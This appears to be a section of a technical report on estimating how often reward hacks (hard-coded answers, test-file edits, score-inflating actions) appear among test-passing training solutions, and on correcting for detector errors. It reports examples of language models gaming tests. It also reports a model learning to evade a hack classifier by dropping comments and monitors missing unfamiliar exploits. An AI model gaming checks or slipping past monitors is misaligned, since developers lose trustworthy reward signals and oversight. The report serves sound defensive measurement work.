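*SimHack* reports a similar pattern in a real language model. In runs that rewarded any program that passed the visible examples, faulty programs were fairly common at first among those that passed only the examples. Clear hard-coding was much rarer, but it came to dominate. Hard-coding works on every problem, although the stored values differ. According to the simulator, hacks on a problem about counting the ways to color a grid did the most to encourage hacking on other problems. A typical hack for it returns 580986 for a five-by-five grid and 0 for any size it does not recognize.

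## How can the share be estimated for a particular dataset?

In *Countdown-Code*, fine-tuning data with about 1.2% hacks led two models to hack on most puzzles after reinforcement learning. A developer who wants to avoid this needs an estimate precise enough to distinguish a hack share of 1% from zero. Published shares vary too much between models and checks for this, so the developer has to inspect the dataset.

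### Sampling by pass rate

A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Apply the collection rule, so that only the samples intended for training remain.
2. Group the problems by pass rate.
3. Draw a random sample of passing solutions from each group, read them and count the hacks.
4. Multiply each group's hack share by the group's fraction of the dataset, and add up the results.

Extra tests can't replace reading the solutions, because an honest solution with a bug can fail them too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compares a weak check with a secure one and notes that many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy solutions.

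The earlier example of 400 problems shows why the groups matter. The exploit rate is 0.5% on every problem, and the honest solve rate ranges from 50% to 0.05%. With 1,000 samples per problem, 2,000 of the 57,550 accepted solutions are hacks. The table compares a single random sample of 150 solutions with a sample of 50 from each group.

| Pass rate of the problems | Passing solutions | Hack share | Solutions inspected in one pooled sample | Hacks expected among them | Hacks expected if 50 are inspected |
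|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 50,500 | 1% | 132 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| About 5% | 5,500 | 9% | 14 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Below 2% | 1,550 | 65% | 4 | 2.6 | 32 |

The pooled sample gives a reasonable estimate of the overall share, 3.5%, but it contains only about four solutions from the hardest problems. There is a 7% chance that it contains no hacks from those problems. Even if two of the four solutions were hacks, the true share in that group could plausibly be from 15% to 85%.

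This matters if the developer later changes the collection rule. Keeping one pass per problem would make the hardest group half of the dataset. Reweighting the group shares to match this mix gives an estimated hack share of about 35%, close to the true 38%. The estimate is slightly low because the hardest problems within that group produce fewer passes, so they were underrepresented among the inspected solutions.

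Frequent hacks raise a hard problem's pass rate, so grouping by pass rate alone makes the problem look easy. Grouping by the type of check as well can help, since it puts problems with the same loophole together.

### Intervals for small counts

Finding no hacks doesn't mean that there are none. If the true share is H, the chance that m inspected solutions contain no hack is (1 − H)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when H is about:

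3 / m

If a sample of 50 solutions contains no hacks, the share in the full dataset could still be as high as 6%. Ruling out a share of 1.2%, the figure in *Countdown-Code*, takes a sample of about 250 solutions with no hacks. At that share, a sample of 50 would contain no hacks more than half the time.

When k of the m solutions are hacks, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable 95% range even for small counts:

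(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(m − k)/m + 0.96)) / (m + 3.84)

Two hacks among 50 solutions, for example, give an estimate of 4% and a range of about 1% to 13%.

A developer interested mainly in the overall share should inspect more solutions from the largest group, while still inspecting enough from the hardest group to measure its share. In the table above, the easiest group is the largest, with 88% of the accepted set. Even if 50 inspected solutions from that group are all clean, the upper limit on its share of hacks is still 6%, which adds over 5 percentage points to the upper limit for the whole dataset.

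Both formulas assume that the inspected solutions are independent, but hacks often cluster on a few problems. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 173,561 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, which had been told to pass the tests by any means necessary. In one part of the test set, 80% of the 333 successful hacks came from three problems. A developer may learn much less from 50 solutions in such a dataset than from 50 independent ones.

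One remedy is to inspect only one or two solutions per problem and weight each by the number of passing solutions its problem has in the dataset. Another is to redraw whole problems at random many times, recalculate the share each time and take the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with 82 scientific papers, redrawing them 10,000 times. Redrawing doesn't help when the inspection found no hacks, because every redraw will also contain none. The 3/m limit, with m as the number of problems inspected, is safer in that case.

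Readers can also disagree about whether an attempt takes a shortcut. A person who had not seen Jiang and colleagues' labels checked 305 of the attempts and agreed with the labels on 97% of them. Five of the nine disagreements were about edits to the test file that the person did not consider shortcuts.

### Correcting for detector errors

Nobody can read tens of thousands of solutions, so developers often use a detector, such as a language model that judges each one. Its *recall*, r, is the fraction of hacks that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, f, is the fraction of honest passing solutions that it flags. The share of passing solutions flagged is then:

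flagged share = r × H + f × (1 − H)

Solving for H gives the corrected hack share:

H = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Correcting for a judge's errors can change the estimated share substantially. In EvilGenie, a GPT-5 judge missed 2 of 12 confirmed hacks, a recall of 83%, and wrongly flagged about 1% of other submissions. If such a judge flags 5% of a dataset, the corrected share is 4.9%. EvilGenie also cites results from METR's more complex tasks, where the recall was the same but the false-alarm rate was 4.6%. With those rates, the corrected share for the same dataset is only 0.5%.

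False alarms distort the estimated share most when reward hacks are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) recommend correcting measurements of rule-breaking content on Pinterest once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged share (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

Missed hacks matter more on hard problems. Given its error rates, the GPT-5 judge would flag 1.8% of solutions in the easiest group in the table, and more than half of those flags would be wrong. In the hardest group, it would flag 54%, nearly all correctly, but the true share of hacks is 65%.

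It therefore makes sense to correct each group separately. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, applies the correction only within a preselected set where 78% of the reports are real cases. According to the paper, even a small false-alarm rate would make the corrected count meaningless when the true share is near one in a thousand.

The error rates are also uncertain. A judge that catches 10 of 12 hacks could have a recall anywhere from 55% to 95%, so if it flags 54% of solutions, the corrected share could be anywhere from 56% to 98%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by repeating the correction 200,000 times with different plausible values for the flagged share and both error rates. It treats recall as uncertain even if the detector missed nothing in the validation sample, which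 is sensible because a judge that caught all 12 hacks could still have a recall of only 78%.

The correction is also unstable when a detector barely distinguishes hacks from honest work, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the corrected share by ten points.

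### When the error rates don't carry over

The formula works only if r and f describe the dataset being measured. They may differ between datasets, partly because detectors find some exploits much more easily than others. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether each solution took a shortcut. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model caught 99% of the hacks among passing solutions when the tests were read-only, but only 6% of the hacking attempts when the tests could be edited. Its recall over the whole test set was 68%, which is far too low for the first kind of problem and far too high for the second.

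Detectors can also miss a larger share of hacks when hacks are rare and the model has no instruction to cheat. Jiang and colleagues removed the sentences that permitted shortcuts from the read-only prompt, which lowered the share of attempts with a hack from 22% to 0.9%. Detectors that use the model's internal activations caught 91–98% of hacks on the main test set, but only about 70–87% of the 37 hacks that still occurred after this change.

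A monitor may miss every instance of an unfamiliar exploit. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested monitors on an agent that had to reconcile a list of orders and was scored on the fraction it marked complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught all ten scripted examples of two exploits described in its instructions. It flagged none of the 30 episodes in which the agent raised its score by adding and completing extra orders, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. No correction based on the known exploits could recover these cases.

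A smaller Llama model flagged all 25 later episodes with extra orders, but its explanations described actions that had not happened. Its high recall on that exploit is therefore weak evidence that it would detect other exploits.

A monitor's error rates measured on all attempts may not apply to passing ones. In Kezendirane's tests, the Llama monitor with one prompt flagged 20 of 35 honest failures and 4 of 9 honest successes. A dataset filtered by tests contains few honest failures, so the monitor's false-alarm rate there could be quite different from its overall rate.

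To measure a detector's recall properly, someone has to read a random sample of the solutions it did not flag. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked these and describe their hack counts as lower bounds. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge recognized only about 20% of the defect patterns in customer transactions, so a lack of flags can be misleading. If a detector with 20% recall and no false alarms flags nothing in 100 solutions, the upper limit on the hack share is 3 / (100 × 0.2), or 15%. If the detector's recall is unknown, the absence of flags gives no useful limit.

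### What remains after filtering

A developer may also use the detector to remove suspected hacks. The share left after filtering is:

(1 − r)h / ((1 − r)h + (1 − f)s)

The next table applies this to a hard problem with an exploit rate of 1% and an honest solve rate of 0.1%.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Hacks left per 100,000 samples | Honest solutions left | Hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
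| 83% | 1% | 167 | 99 | 63% |
| 90% | 0% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 99% | 0% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

On an easy problem with an honest solve rate of 50%, a filter that catches 90% of reward hacks and flags no honest solutions would lower the hacks' share of passing solutions from 2% to 0.2%.

The hacks that remain after filtering are also harder to detect. Suppose a dataset has 100 hard-coded solutions and 100 that edit the tests, and a detector catches 99% of the hard-coded solutions and 6% of the test edits. Removing what it catches leaves about one hard-coded solution and 94 test edits. Running the same detector again would find almost nothing, so estimating the share in the filtered dataset requires a person or a different detector to check a new sample.

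Recall can fall sharply if the detector's score becomes part of the reward. Jiang and colleagues used a simple text classifier to penalize hacks during reinforcement learning. By step 240, 339 of 344 hacks scored below the midpoint of the classifier's scale. The model had largely stopped writing comments in these solutions, and hacks again made up 46% of passing training samples.

### The exploit rate that a target allows

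The formula for the hack share can also be turned around to find how much hacking a developer can tolerate. To keep the share at or below a target H, the exploit rate must satisfy:

h ≤ s × H / (1 − H)

To keep hacks to at most 5% of test-passing solutions, the hack rate h can be at most one nineteenth of the honest solve rate s. If the model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time, the limit is about 0.5%. If it solves the problem honestly 0.1% of the time, the limit is about 0.005%, or one hack in 19,000 samples. A filter that catches 90% of hacks with no false alarms raises each limit tenfold.

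To show directly that h is this low, the developer would need about 57,000 samples without a successful hack, by the 3/n rule. Only about 57 of those samples, the honest solutions, would need to be read.

Pooling similar problems reduces the number of samples needed on each. With 100 problems, about 570 samples per problem would be enough to put an upper limit on the average exploit rate. Individual problems could still have much higher rates, and finding no exploits in these samples would be only weak evidence that the model won't find any later in training.

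### Importance sampling

The research group EleutherAI tested whether importance sampling could estimate rare exploit rates with fewer samples. The method starts answers in ways that make hacks more common, then scales down each hack by how much less often the original model would start that way. If an altered model writes a certain opening once in 10 samples and the original writes it once in 10,000, each hack that follows that opening counts as one thousandth of a hack.

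EleutherAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on exploits and saved checkpoints at several points in training. It trained another copy of the model on exploit solutions without any reasoning, then had this copy reason about the test problems. It gave the first words of that reasoning to the model under study, which completed the answer. For comparison, EleutherAI measured the exploit rate directly at the early checkpoints, using 64 ordinary attempts per problem.

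| Checkpoint | Exploit rate measured directly | Importance-sampling estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 228 | 61% | 110% |

The early estimates were too low by factors of roughly 600 to 100,000. The estimates came within a factor of about six only after hacks were common enough to measure directly, and some later estimates of the rate were above 100%, which is impossible.

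The errors are dangerous because they make the model look safer than it is. On a problem with an honest solve rate of 0.1%, the first estimate implies a hack share of 0.0003%, while the directly measured hack rate implies about 22%. The measured rate is also rough, since it rests on only a few exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but it is more than five times the tolerable rate of 0.005%.

The method failed because the openings were about exploiting the check, while most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this kind of failure under-coverage, meaning that the altered model rarely produces some of the routes the original model takes. EleutherAI says the early exploits looked accidental,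 so some may be closer to honest false passes than to deliberate hacks.

The trend was more useful than the estimates. The trend over the first three checkpoints used for prediction separated all six cases where an exploit type later exceeded a 10% rate from all ten where it did not. But this was an easy test, because most of the ten came from models that EleutherAI had not trained on exploits.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It samples from the original model and devotes more of the budget to partial answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. The paper reports better estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. The method could be difficult to apply to early reward hacks if the partial answers look like ordinary work.

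### Reviews during large training runs

Developers of large models already inspect passing samples during training, mainly to find hacks rather than estimate their share. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with over 100 million samples. On software tasks, a judge examined solutions that passed the tests, and any it classified as successful hacks earned no reward for correctness.

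Reflection AI also ran two reviews of groups of attempts. When no attempt at a task passed, "task-health" judges checked whether the task was really difficult or had unclear instructions, a broken environment or faulty grading. When passing solutions looked suspicious, "reward-integrity" judges checked whether the solutions exploited gaps in the tests or whether the hidden tests required something the task didn't justify.

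The task-health review helps estimate the hack share by identifying broken problems, so a developer can discount any later passes on them. The reward-integrity review also helps by finding actual hacks, but it can't give their share on its own because it starts from suspicious solutions instead of a random sample.

Changes to the judge also make comparisons over time difficult. Reflection AI updated the judging rules during the run as the model discovered new hacks. If more solutions are flagged after an update, the model may be hacking more, or the judge may be catching a larger share of the hacks. Running the new rules on older samples would help distinguish the two.

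*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports audits of the model's training run every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. The audits looked for signs such as attempts to read the grader's files, and for many sessions with exactly the same score, which often come from a constant answer. They also included reconstructing the three best results in each environment to check what each one did. The sessions found in these ways are good places to look for hacks, but they are not representative of all passing samples.

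A developer can turn such a search into an estimate by also reading a random sample of the solutions that did not look suspicious. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 passing solutions, and the developer reads all 50 and confirms 40 hacks. The developer then reads 100 of the other 950 at random and finds one more. At that rate, the 950 would contain about 9.5 hacks, which together with the 40 confirmed hacks gives a total share of about 5%. The 95% range is roughly 4% to 9%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 850 solutions that nobody has read.
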